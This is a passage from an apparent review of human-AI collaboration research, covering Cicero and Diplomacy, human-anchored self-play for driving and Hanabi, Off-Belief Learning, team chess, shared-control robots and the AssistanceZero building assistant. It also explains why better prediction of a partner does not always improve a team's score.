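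An agent can score well in Diplomacy through better tactics or well-timed betrayal without being a good ally. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore asked three expert players to judge how well each agent cooperated. Each expert reviewed seven anonymised games per agent.

All three experts chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which. One picked Diplodocus-High, while another said it was the agent they would least like to work with, because it seemed "very much in it for itself". Two experts rated BRBot's cooperation as poor. The third thought it tried too hard to cooperate, offering help to every neighbour at once, so that none of them could learn anything from its offers. The same expert said that DORA misjudged what people were likely to do. These opinions favour the anchored agents, but they come from three people who read records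 of games and did not play as the agents' allies.

### Cicero and negotiation in words

In ordinary Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before each turn. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, an agent that negotiates in English. It learned from about 125,000 online games, about 40,000 of which included messages.

Cicero's human model uses the board and the players' messages to predict what each player will do. A planning program takes these predictions as the anchor and adjusts them toward orders that would benefit each player. It then chooses Cicero's own orders with a weaker pull toward the anchor. A language model writes messages that fit the plan, and filters remove nonsense and messages that would harm Cicero's position.

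In one example, Cicero is playing France and offers to end a fight with England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will retreat, so it withdraws its own fleet. If England responds with hostility, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack and keeps its defences in place. If England demands that France abandon two important territories in return, Cicero refuses. The anchor lets a promise change Cicero's predictions, while the estimated values keep Cicero from trusting every message.

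Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, more than twice their average of 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The players learned that they had faced an AI only after the research ended. Only the complete system took part, so the result doesn't show how much the anchor contributed.

Cicero may not have won by cooperating well. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran about two dozen further games between people and Cicero. Cicero won nearly all of them, even against top players. But people could reliably tell it was an AI, and it was less persuasive than human players. Its messages were more like business deals than attempts to build an alliance.

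Wongkamjan and colleagues also had copies of Cicero play 180 games with one another, and limited what some of them could say. The most helpful form of communication gained a player only 0.2 supply centres on average, which could be due to chance. Playing as France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8. Talking to people may help more than talking to copies, but Cicero's victories seem to come more from strategy than from conversation.

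### Driving in simulated traffic

Driving also depends on conventions, which drivers rarely have time to discuss. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained simulated drivers whose only reward was for reaching a destination. The reward didn't specify which side of the road to use or how much distance to keep. Drivers that train with copies of themselves may also pass closer to one another than people would find comfortable, because every copy reacts in the same way.

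To correct this, Cornelisse and Vinitsky added a small penalty for driving differently from a model trained to imitate human drivers. That model had learned from only 30 minutes of driving recorded by self-driving test vehicles. They tested the AI drivers in 10,000 new traffic scenes, first with copies of themselves and then among cars that replayed the recorded movements of real traffic.

| Driver | Collisions with own copies | Collisions in recorded traffic | Reached destination in recorded traffic |
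|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% |
| Self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| Self-play with pull towards the clone | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |

The pull towards human driving nearly halved collisions in recorded traffic. It also made the drivers more realistic: it more than halved the distance between their routes and the ones people had taken. The clone collided about as rarely, but it often left the road and was much less likely to reach its destination.

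Recorded cars are a poor substitute for human drivers because they cannot react. They won't brake for a car in their path or use a gap that another driver leaves. The test therefore shows whether an AI fits in with typical human movements, but not whether it and a person can adjust to each other. Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest letting people drive alongside the AI in virtual reality.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems from 2025 that took the idea in opposite directions. SPACeR used a much larger anchor, trained on all 500,000 traffic scenes in a public dataset. GIGAFLOW used no human driving data and still produced cautious, natural-looking driving. However, its designers had to tune nine parts of the reward by hand, so their own knowledge of good driving partly replaced the human data.

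Cornelisse and colleagues then measured how much human data the anchor needs. They trained AI drivers on about 63 years of simulated experience, with anchors built from different amounts of human driving. In recorded traffic, drivers without an anchor caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes. The rate fell to 1.4% with ten minutes of human data and 0.7% with 30 minutes, and more data made little difference. A model that learned mainly by imitation from 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes.

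The crashes were also less severe. Of the collisions caused by drivers without an anchor, 23.3% changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2.0% for anchored drivers. But the anchored drivers took much longer to reach their destinations, and slower driving prevents some crashes by itself. These figures don't separate the benefit of following human conventions from the benefit of slowing down.

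The anchor also made drivers leave the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes with 30 minutes of human data compared with 0.6% without an anchor. This cancelled out the reduction in collisions, so the share of trips completed without either problem was practically the same, at 96.8% and 96.7%. Off-road driving also increased slightly in the 2024 study, whose clone often left the road. An AI anchored to a clone can pick up the clone's faults along with people's conventions.

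By a standard measure of realism, the imitation model drove more like people than the anchored drivers did, but it caused more collisions. The anchored drivers' collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8% in the 200 hardest scenes. Cornelisse and colleagues also tested their drivers among simple rule-based cars that do react, but no human drivers took part, so we don't yet know whether people would find the anchored drivers easier to share a road with.

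## Why better prediction does not always raise the team's score

Suppose an AI has to choose between two plans. Plan A earns the team 8 points if the person follows the AI's lead and 1 point if they don't. Plan B earns 5 points whatever the person does. If the person follows with probability p, plan A earns 8p + (1 − p) = 1 + 7p points on average, which is more than plan B earns when p is above 4/7, or about 57%.

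Now suppose that the person follows 60% of the time, but the AI's human model predicts 95%. The AI chooses plan A, which is the right choice, so this large error does not lower the team's score. Suppose that another person follows 55% of the time and the model predicts 60%, an error of only 5 percentage points. The AI chooses plan A again, but it now earns 4.85 points on average, 0.15 fewer than plan B.

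The usual measures of prediction don't show which errors lower the team's score. The harmless error raises the model's cross-entropy about a hundred times as much as the one that lowers the score. Neither error changes the model's accuracy, because both people are more likely than not to follow and the model predicts that they will. Accuracy depends on whether a forecast is above or below 50%, but the threshold for this decision is 57%. That threshold would be different with other payoffs, so the value of a better model also depends on the task.

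### How errors add up over a game

In a longer game, one wrong prediction can affect everything afterwards, but the damage is limited if the model is nearly right in every situation. The standard measure of how close the model is to the person is *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each action. For the person who follows 55% of the time and the model that predicts 60%, it is 5%.

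Suppose that the total variation is at most ε in every situation, that the game lasts T steps, and that each step earns between 0 and R points. Take any policy for the AI and compare its games with the model to its games with the person. One can imagine both games drawing on the same luck, so that at each step the model and the person do the same thing except with probability ε. The chance that the two games have come apart by step t is then at most tε. Until they come apart they earn the same points, and afterwards they differ by at most R per step. Over the whole game, the average scores therefore differ by at most

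εR(1 + 2 + … + T) = εRT(T + 1)/2.

This limit applies twice. The AI plays the best response to the model, which may do worse with the person than it did with the model. The best response to the person may do better with the person than it would have done with the model. With the model, the AI's policy scores at least as high as any other, so with the person it can fall short of the best possible by at most the sum of the two gaps, which is

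εRT(T + 1).

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the general result behind this calculation. The result covers any agent that plans with a slightly wrong model of its environment, and the AI's environment includes its human partner.

For the single choice between plans A and B, with ε at 5% and R at 8, the formula allows a loss of up to 0.8 points, and the actual loss was 0.15. Over 400 steps, the length of the original Overcooked games, the most any policy could lose is RT, the total for earning the maximum at every step. The formula gives a lower limit than RT only if ε is below 1/401, or about 0.25%. Lobel and Parr also prove a sharper version, which uses the fact that two games can diverge only once, but this raises the threshold only to about 0.4%. To rule out any loss that could really occur, ε would have to be lower still, because no team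 can deliver a soup at every step and so the real maximum loss is below RT.

No human model is likely to be that accurate. If a person takes some action 60% of the time, estimating that rate with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points takes about 38,000 observations of the same situation. Carroll and colleagues recorded about that many decisions for an entire kitchen.

The formula describes the worst case, in which a wrong prediction loses the team all the points it could still have earned. In Overcooked, the loss is usually smaller. If the AI expects someone to fetch a dish and they fetch an onion, the team loses a few seconds. But serious errors do happen, as when the planner got stuck in a loop with its partner. So a fairly accurate model may produce a good partner or a useless one, with no general guarantee either way.

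### Errors that prediction tests miss

The formula also requires the model to be accurate in every situation, but researchers measure its average accuracy over the situations in records of people playing with one another. Suppose one situation makes up one in 10,000 of these. Even if the model is always wrong there, its measured accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points. An AI that trains with this model can steer every game into that situation, and it will learn to do so if the model's mistake earns more points.

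Training tries out a huge number of ways to play and keeps those that score best with the clone. A way of playing can score well because it is good or because the clone's errors favour it, so training selects for play that benefits from those errors as well as for good play.

Hu and colleagues anchored their Hanabi AI to human play partly because an AI trained with a clone of human players can learn to exploit the clone's errors. People who play with such an AI may quit because its moves seem to make no sense. Collecting more human games does little to prevent this if nobody in those games plays with such a partner.

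### The Hanabi challenge

The Hanabi challenge that Dizdarević and colleagues set up in 2025 scores the same agents on both teamwork and resemblance to people. Entrants may train on 3,079 public games between people. Their agent then plays 1,000 games with human proxies for each number of players. Entrants can also have the agent scored on how well it predicts moves in human games that the organisers keep hidden. The proxies run on the organisers' server, so nobody can train an agent with them. Entrants must register in advance and can take the test only once.

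Dizdarević and colleagues built the proxies from 147,621 games on the website hanab.live, 101,096 with two players and 46,525 with three. The players follow the H-group conventions, a written collection of strategies that they combine in different ways. They play well, with the two-player teams averaging 23.1 points out of 25.

Clones trained on these games predicted people well but played unreliably. They scored zero in 11–18% of two-player games and 66–76% of three-player games when playing with copies of themselves. The researchers therefore trained them further in self-play, with a penalty for departing from the original clone's choices. The four resulting proxies, two for each number of players, scored zero in fewer than 0.4% of games.

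Dizdarević and colleagues checked that the proxies still played like people. The proxies cooperated well with the original clones, which suggests they had kept the same conventions. In hidden two-player games, their top-ranked move matched the human move 63% of the time, compared with 67% for the clones. With three players, the figures were 44% and 51%. The proxies gave hints about as often as people did, and had about as much information on the cards they played. In one game that the researchers analysed move by move, the proxies followed the conventions 88% of the time.

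Another experiment showed that the penalty was essential. An agent that started from a clone but trained without the penalty matched only 33% of human moves and coordinated poorly with that clone.

These checks are good evidence that the proxies behave like people in ordinary positions, but weaker evidence about how the proxies react to an unusual partner, because the comparisons involve only human records and clones of those records. The table shows the two-player challenge results for the agents that took both tests.

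| Agent | Human games used | Average score with proxies | Cross-entropy on human moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | None | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | Public set | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play, which discourages conventions based on arbitrary labels | None | 13.91 | 7.81 |
| Clone with further self-play and a penalty | Public set | 12.76 | 0.96 |
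| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Clone | Public set | 2.12 | 0.86 |

The clone predicted best, with the lowest cross-entropy, but had the lowest score. The agent with the highest score was trained without any human games. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, averaged 9.91 points over 100 games even when its instructions included the conventions, though coding agents have since done far better.

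### Off-Belief Learning

If copies of a self-play agent happen to hint at a card's colour only when the card is playable, "green" comes to mean "play this". *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) prevents this by having the agent interpret every earlier move as if it came from a fixed policy, π₀, while expecting future moves to come from the policy it is now learning.

Let x be a hand of cards that a player might be holding, and let P(x) be its probability given the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. After the partner has made moves a₁, a₂ and so on, the agent's belief is

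P(x | moves) ∝ P(x) · π₀(a₁ | x) · π₀(a₂ | x) · …

If π₀ plays at random, each move is equally likely whatever the hand is, so the extra factors are the same for every x and cancel out, leaving only P(x). A hint of "green" then means only that the card is green.

In a small test game, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and gain half a point.

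Self-play agents use the light as a code for the pet and score 10 with their own copies. But half of them use "on" for a cat and half for a dog, so agents from different training runs lose 10 points about as often as they win 10. With Off-Belief Learning, Bob infers nothing from the light, so Alice removes the barrier and the pair reliably scores 5. An agent that learned the best response to a random partner would instead end the game for 1 point, because it would expect Bob to guess at random even after seeing the pet. Off-Belief Learning avoids this because it assumes that only past actions were random.

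The method can then add inference in stages. The agent that treats past moves as random is level 1. A level 2 agent assumes that past moves came from a level 1 player, who shares useful facts and makes sensible plays. If its partner avoids a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner probably knows something. A level 3 agent assumes that past moves came from a level 2 player, and so on.

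In theory, the policy at each level is completely determined by the one below it, so separate training runs should arrive at the same policy. In Hanabi they nearly did. Level 1 agents averaged 20.9 points both with their own copies and with agents from other runs, while level 4 agents averaged 24.1 with their own copies and 23.8 with agents from other runs. With a model trained to imitate human play in games from another website, the average rose from 13.6 at level 1 to 16.8 at level 4, compared with 8.6 for Other-Play.

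Off-Belief Learning cites experiments in which people reason about one another only a few steps deep. The method therefore fits a general theory of how people think, although it needs no records of human play. This makes it good evidence that an AI can do without a model of individual decisions, at least when the test partner is a proxy for a human.

However, its success is less certain than the challenge suggests. In later tests by Chirra and colleagues, level 4 agents averaged 19.70 with the same proxies, close to the 19.41 averaged by the best response to a clone. Agents trained up to level 6 with a different learning algorithm coordinated slightly better with agents from other training runs than the level 4 agents did, but averaged only 14.92 with the proxies. Independently trained agents can therefore converge on a way of playing that works better with one another than with partners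 who play like people.

### Playing like a person and responding to one

The cross-entropy column in the challenge results measures how human-like an agent's play is, by comparing the agent's own choices with what a person did in the same position. It doesn't measure how well the agent predicts its partner's moves, so the results don't show that predicting people has little to do with working well with them.

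Predicting what a person will do and collaborating well with them are different abilities. Suppose a person in Overcooked always fetches onions and never touches the dishes. The best partner for this person fetches the dishes. If we scored that partner on whether it would do what the person does, it would be wrong every time, even if it predicted all of the person's moves correctly.

Something similar happened in Hanabi. The best response to a clone had a cross-entropy of 10.82 on human moves, much worse than the maximum of 3.0 for an agent that gave equal probability to all 20 possible moves. It put nearly all its probability on its own preferred moves and almost none on the alternatives that people often chose. Its first choice matched 25% of human moves, compared with 46% for the clone. But it had learned during training how the clone responds to hints, and it averaged 19.41 points with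 the proxies.

A simpler explanation for the clone's low score is that copying most of a person's moves is not enough when a third mistake reduces the score to zero. A two-player game lasts about 66 turns, so each player has about 33. A player who wrongly plays a card on one turn in ten will make at least three such mistakes in about two-thirds of games, even with a perfect partner. The clone's median score was zero. The clone may still be useful for training, since an AI can learn from a partner's typical reactions even if that partner's mistakes often bring the score to zero.

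To measure an agent's foresight directly, the challenge would need to score its forecasts of what the partner will do next. Many agents don't produce such forecasts, because they learn only which of their own moves tend to work.

Language models produce forecasts when prompted, but an accurate forecast is useful only if it affects what the model does. *Position* (2024), a critique of existing tests of whether language models understand other minds, distinguishes predicting another agent's behaviour from doing well in a task with that agent, and argues that most tests measure only the prediction. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a gap between knowing and doing, in which a model's stated predictions do not reliably indicate how it then acts.

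### The same method with a better clone

It is more informative to compare two AIs that learned in the same way from clones of different quality. Dizdarević and colleagues trained one AI as a best response to a clone trained on the public games, and another as a best response to a clone trained on their entire collection, which is about 50 times as large for two-player games and 40 times as large for three-player games.

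| Players | Clone's accuracy: public games | Clone's accuracy: all games | AI's score: public games | AI's score: all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 46% | 67% | 19.41 | 22.59 |
| Three | 40% | 51% | 11.89 | 18.80 |

With the method held fixed, the more accurate clone produced the better partner at both player counts. Supporters of human models would expect this result, and it is the strongest evidence for their view in the challenge.

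The AI's score rose more with three players than with two, even though the clone's accuracy rose less. With three players, accuracy rose by 11 percentage points and the score by 6.9 points, compared with 21 percentage points and 3.2 points with two. One reason is that the two-player AI had less room to improve. At 22.59 points, it was already close to the 22.76 that the two-player proxies average with copies of themselves.

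Some of the gain may not carry over to people, because the large clone learned from the same games as the proxies and may share their faults. But at least part of it probably will. The public games are a sample of the full collection, so both AIs practised with imitations of the same community. Training on more games mainly made the clone more like the proxies, which predict people's moves in ordinary positions better than the small clone does (63% of two-player moves against 46%). An AI that works better with the proxies in those positions should usually work better with people too. This is least certain for rare moves and for situations that no human team would get into.

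Building the clone and the proxies from different people's games would remove some of the overlap. Dizdarević and colleagues tested both AIs only with the proxies, so another option is to test them with the convention-following bot that Chirra and colleagues used.

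## Choosing actions with a forecast of the partner

An AI can also consult a human model during the task itself. Before each action, it forecasts how its partner will respond to each of its options, estimates how well the team would then do, and picks the option with the best average result. Let h(b | s, a) be the forecast probability that the partner answers action a in situation s with action b, and let V(s, a, b) be the team's expected score after both actions. The AI chooses the a that maximises

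Σ h(b | s, a) · V(s, a, b),

where the sum runs over the partner's possible responses b.

Suppose an AI and a weaker player form a chess team in which the AI names a piece and its partner chooses where to move it. The best knight move gives the team a 70% chance of winning, but the partner finds it only 30% of the time, and otherwise the chance is 40%. Naming the knight therefore gives the team a 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 40 = 49% chance of winning. The best rook move gives only a 60% chance, but the partner finds it 90% of the time, and otherwise the chance is 45%. Naming the rook therefore gives the team a 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 45 = 58.5% chance.

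An engine that assumes perfect play would name the knight and lose the team 9.5 percentage points. The knight would be the better choice if the partner found the knight move more than about 62% of the time. The AI can change its choice when the forecast changes, without new training. However, it has to do more computing during the game, and errors in the forecast directly affect its decisions.

### Team chess with a weaker partner

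*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) tested this idea in two team versions of chess, in which each side has a strong player and a weak one. In one version, a coin toss before each move decides which teammate makes it. In the other, called *hand and brain*, the strong player (the brain) names a type of piece, and the weak player (the hand) chooses a move with it. The weak player was Maia, the network trained to predict human moves, and the strong player to beat was Leela.

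The coin version rewards moves that are easy to follow up. Suppose that a sharp attack wins 80% of the time if the next move is precise and 30% otherwise, and that Maia finds the precise move 20% of the time. The strong player makes the next move half the time and always gets it right, and Maia makes it the other half. The attack then wins 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30) = 60% of the time. A quiet move that wins 65% of the time, whoever plays next, is better, but Leela would value the attack at 80% and choose it.

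The study built three agents to take the strong player's place:

- The *tree agent* searches many moves ahead, as an ordinary engine does, but uses Maia's predictions wherever the weak player would be choosing.
- The *expector agent* looks only a short way ahead and picks the option with the highest expected chance of winning, given what Maia is likely to do.
- The *attuned agent* learned from team games with Maia as its partner, so it makes no explicit forecast during play.

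The agents beat Leela in both team games, scoring up to 66.5% of the points, where evenly matched teams would score 50%. They lost heavily to Leela at ordinary chess, so being a good partner for a weak player is a different skill from being strong. It is also different from playing like the weak player, because Maia did worse than the new agents when it took the strong player's place. The strong player has to find good plans and predict what its partner will do with them.

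These results are close to a best case for forecasting, because an agent that consulted Maia had an exact model of its partner when that partner was Maia. The original Maia networks match only about half of real people's moves. The researchers also tried other weak programs as partners but left tests with people to future work.

The other team also had a weak player, and part of the agents' success came from leading that player into errors. An agent that can predict which moves a weak player will miss can keep its partner out of situations that require those moves and create such situations for the other team. The final score combines these two effects, though only helping the partner is collaboration.

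In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 members of a chess club played hand and brain with Maia itself as their teammate, choosing before every move whether to be the hand or the brain. They usually kept the role they had, and their team's moves tended to be worse after a switch. Many felt that naming the piece gave them more control than moving it.

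Nargund and colleagues also trained a program to predict the switches from the players' gaze and the state of the game. It scored 0.56 on a measure where random guessing would get 0.39 and perfect prediction 1. So an AI teammate could, to some extent, forecast both which job its partner wants and which move they will make. The trial included none of the three agents from 2024, and no one appears to have tested those with people yet. Volunteers should be easy to find, since the public website Maia Chess already offers a hand-and-brain mode.

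### Helping before the goal is clear

In many tasks, the hard part is working out what the person wants. Someone steering a robot arm with a joystick may be reaching for any of several objects. In *shared control*, the robot adds its own movements to the person's. In the standard method, the robot predicts the person's most likely goal and helps only once its confidence in that prediction is high enough.

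Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, had the robot help with all possible goals at once, in proportion to their probability. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the person wants a cup and a 40% chance that they want a canteen. Heading straight for the cup saves 3 seconds if the guess is right and wastes 2 if it is wrong, so it saves 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1 second on average. Moving forward between the two objects saves 2 seconds in either case, so the robot can choose the better action without knowing the goal.

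The probabilities come from the person's joystick movements. If uₜ is the movement at time t and xₜ is the position of the arm, the probability of goal g is

P(g | movements) ∝ P(g) · P(u₁ | x₁, g) · P(u₂ | x₂, g) · …

The factors P(uₜ | xₜ, g) come from the noisy-choice model, in which people usually move efficiently towards their goal. The calculation leaves out the robot's own contribution to the movement. Otherwise, each time the robot moved towards the cup, it would become more confident that the person wanted the cup.

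To save computing time, the robot plans as if it will learn the person's true goal immediately after its next action. It therefore never moves just to find out what the person wants. In the experiment, it also assumed that the person would stop steering and let it finish the job, so it forecast the person's goal but not their next movement.

Ten people with experience in robotics picked up objects with both methods. They were faster with the new one (p = .006) and used the joystick less (p = .021). But they felt less in control, and one said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". They also tended to prefer the standard method, although this difference in preference was not significant.

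*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) extended the work to a harder task, in which 22 people used a robot arm to spear a piece of food with a fork. The most tedious step, turning the fork to point down, came at the start, before the standard method could predict which piece the person wanted. That method gave no help for the first 29.4 seconds on average, while people using the new method finished the whole task in 18.5 seconds. They also succeeded more often with the new method and ranked it higher. A fully automatic arm was faster, but it chose the food itself, and one participant complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

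In another experiment, each person tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped them, and the two could not easily work on the same box at once. One robot kept updating its forecast of which box the person would go to next. It never came within 8 centimetres of the person's hand, while a robot that committed to a forecast once it was 50% confident did so 0.44% of the time. But constant replanning made the robot slow. Teams took 65.9 seconds with it, 60.6 with the robot that committed early, and 58.6 with a robot that ignored the person and stamped the boxes in a random order. The robot that kept updating was best if avoiding near-collisions matters more, but if speed matters more, the robot with no forecast tied for first with the one that committed early, because the difference between them was small.

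For all of these robots, the researchers wrote the human model by hand instead of training it on a large set of records. The model was a simple rule based on their observation that people move at a steady speed and slow down near the object. This was enough to make the help useful, at least when there were only a few possible goals.

Newer systems can handle less structured tasks. The robot in *Assistron* (2026) uses a general-purpose robot model, which turns images and language into actions, to help interpret spoken commands and joystick movements. Seventeen novices used it to put objects back in a given arrangement that the robot did not know, and they spent half as much time actively steering as with a plain joystick. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), 12 people worked with a robot that had no list of possible tasks and began with no skills, so they had to steer it through the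 entire first task.

Researchers have also tried to address the complaint about a robot with a mind of its own. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), 25 people tested several interfaces for using a robot arm to sort objects and put them on shelves. In both tasks, 88% preferred an interface in which the robot gave them visual or auditory feedback. The rest preferred either shared control without feedback or steering the arm by themselves. People may therefore accept help from a robot more readily when they can tell what it is doing.

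### Assuming that people have goals

The shared-control robots were built on the assumption that people pursue goals, which a behaviour clone does not need. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared these two kinds of prediction in simulated driving.

A robot car is in the middle of three lanes, with trucks ahead in the middle and right lanes. Another car is behind the robot, in the middle or left lane. The robot gets the most reward by moving into the left lane ahead of the other car, which works only if the other driver makes room. The other driver is a program that balances making progress against keeping its distance, staying in lane and driving smoothly.

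The goal-based predictor assumed that the driver cared about these things and learned from data how much each one mattered. The alternative, a neural network, learned to predict the driver's movements directly. Both first learned from records of the driver alone on the road. The robot using the goal-based predictor merged ahead of the driver from the beginning, because the predictor assumed that the driver wanted to avoid a crash and would slow down for a car that moved in front. The network's data had no examples of the driver reacting to another car, so it predicted no reaction, and the robot using it waited for the driver to pass.

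More data did not necessarily help the network. In records where the robot kept a constant speed, the driver reacted only mildly. When the robot collected its own data, it never tried to merge ahead, so it never learned that the driver would make room. The network matched the goal-based predictor only when the researchers also gave it records from a robot that already followed the best plan, and even then it needed about ten times as much data.

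The first comparison favoured the goal-based predictor, because its assumptions about the driver were exactly right. Swamy and colleagues therefore changed the driver in eight ways, including versions that had blind spots, planned only one step ahead, or panicked when a car came close. The network matched the goal-based predictor in most of these cases but never outperformed it.

However, the goal-based predictor did not keep its lead by predicting better. One version of the driver was aggressive and tried to stay in front of the robot. The goal-based predictor wrongly predicted that this driver would slow down, so the robot merged ahead. With a correct prediction, the robot would have waited, because it planned only a few steps ahead and the benefit of merging came later. Merging gave a higher reward over the whole drive, so the wrong prediction made up for the short planning horizon. Swamy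 and colleagues conclude that "better predictions do not always lead to better plans".

An earlier version of the study had an even clearer case, in which the robot approached from behind to get the driver to move aside. Most wrong predictions still had the driver moving out of the way, so they led to the right plan.

The study is limited as evidence about collaboration because no people took part and the score was the robot's own reward rather than a joint one. Cutting in front of an aggressive driver, for example, may increase the robot's reward while making things worse for everyone else on the road.

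### A building assistant that guesses the plan

The robots in the grasping and feeding experiments chose among three objects. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger problem, using a block-building game modelled on Minecraft. A person can see the plan of a house and an assistant can't, but both earn a point for each correct block placed or removed and lose one for each mistake. This is an *assistance game*, in which the two players share a goal that only the person knows. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, so the assistant cannot consider them one by one.

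The assistant, also called AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero. Its network takes in everything that has happened so far and produces four outputs:

- probabilities for its own next action;
- an estimate of the points still to come;
- the probability of each type of block at each place in the finished house;
- probabilities for the person's next action.

A tree search combines these outputs. It tries an action for the assistant, draws a response from the forecast of the person, and calculates the expected points from the block probabilities. It then continues from the new situation. After many simulations, the assistant favours the actions the search tried most often, since the search returns to promising ones. During training, the network learns to make the same choices as the search and to forecast more accurately.

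The table shows results with a simulated person, a clone trained on human building sessions. It compares these results with those of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from points alone, without a separate forecast.

| Assistant | Blocks placed or removed by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | – |
| PPO | 203 | 0% |
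| PPO with extra guidance in training | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 27% |
| AssistanceZero without search during the game | 158 | 27% |

PPO's first attempts at building were usually wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero avoided this problem by learning to guess the plan separately from learning how to act. The last row shows that the search made no difference after training. By then the network had learned to choose well by itself, so the forecasts were useful mainly for training it. An AI may therefore benefit from a forecast of its partner without calculating one before every move.

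### Which human model makes the best assistant?

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared eight human models. Two were agents trained with reinforcement learning to build the house efficiently. Three were clones trained on different subsets of a small dataset of 18 sessions with five people. In half of those sessions, an experienced player acted as the assistant. The last three combined the same clones with the anchored search of Jacob and colleagues. The table shows the two efficient builders and the clone trained on all 18 sessions, with and without the search.

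| Human model | Cross-entropy on people with an assistant | Share of the house finished alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.24 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.52 | 100% |
| Clone | 1.99 | 41% |
| Clone with anchored search | 2.20 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The clone predicted people's actions best but built at about half their speed, probably because its small errors added up over a session. The version with search predicted slightly less accurately but built at nearly human speed.

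The researchers then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The clones with search seemed to produce the best assistants overall, and the two efficient builders produced the worst. Records of human behaviour therefore helped, but the model with the lowest cross-entropy did not produce the best assistant. Yang and colleagues found much the same in Overcooked. The test partners in both comparisons were programs, and six of the eight in this one had learned from the same few sessions.

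In the trial with people, Laidlaw and colleagues used the version of AssistanceZero trained with the clone with search. Sixteen people each built one house five times: once for practice, then alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human, and with an assistant trained by imitation. The order of the last four varied. People placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Their average helpfulness rating on a five-point scale was 3.1 for AssistanceZero, 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant, and 4.0 for the human expert.

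Participants were impressed by how the AI learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person removed one or two blocks, it also removed other misplaced blocks. This suggests that it treated the person's actions as evidence about the plan, as the shared-control robots treated joystick movements.

The imitation-trained assistant had also learned from human records, including examples of an expert helping, but it copied what a helper would do instead of working out what would help, as AssistanceZero did. The trial therefore supports using human data to predict the partner rather than only to imitate a good assistant. However, people tried an assistant based on only one of the eight human models, so the trial can't show whether one based on a better model would have helped them more.

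### Estimating the partner's strategy during play

An AI can also estimate which strategy its partner is following instead of predicting each action. The agent in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) does this in a version of Overcooked. In a trial with data from 119 people, each person played four-minute rounds with this agent, with an agent trained using GAMMA, the partner generator of Liang and colleagues, and with an agent that was a best response to a population of agents. The researchers limited how fast the agents could act so that they would not win by speed alone. The agent that estimated strategies scored higher than the other two (p < .05), and people found teamwork with it more fluent.

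*Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) describes an agent that learns a set of skills, each pairing a pattern of partner behaviour with a suitable response. Playing Overcooked with people, it earned 22–47% more joint reward than HiPT, an earlier method. Both trials suggest that agents collaborate better when they recognise what a partner is doing and adapt to it. However, the agents in each trial differed in their training as well as in how they treated their partners, so the scores do not show how much of the gain came from better forecasts.

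## Predicting how people use advice

An AI can give a doctor its opinion on a scan, but the doctor still makes the diagnosis. Lenders and courts can use AI in the same way, and the law sometimes requires a person to make the decision. The useful things to predict are when the person would make a mistake alone, as in the chess blunder predictions, and when they will accept advice.

### Two advisers

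In this example, 60 of 100 cases are easy and 40 are hard. A person working alone gets 90% of the easy cases and half of the hard ones right, or 74 in all. Adviser A is right on 85% of each kind. Adviser B is right on 75% of the easy cases and 90% of the hard ones. The table shows how many of the 100 cases end up right.

| Adviser | Adviser alone | Person takes advice on hard cases only | Person always takes advice |
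|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 88 | 85 |
| B | 81 | 90 | 81 |

A is more accurate than B, so it is the better adviser for someone who always follows advice. B is better for someone who listens only on hard cases, because that person ignores its mistakes on easy ones.

Real people probably fall in between. If a person takes all the advice on hard cases and takes it on a random share q of the easy ones, the team gets 88 − 3q cases right with A and 90 − 9q with B. B is better only when q is below one third. If a designer chose B expecting people to ignore advice on easy cases, but they followed it on half of them, the team would get fewer cases right than with A. The gain from B therefore depends on an accurate model of how people use advice.

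### Training an adviser for the team's result

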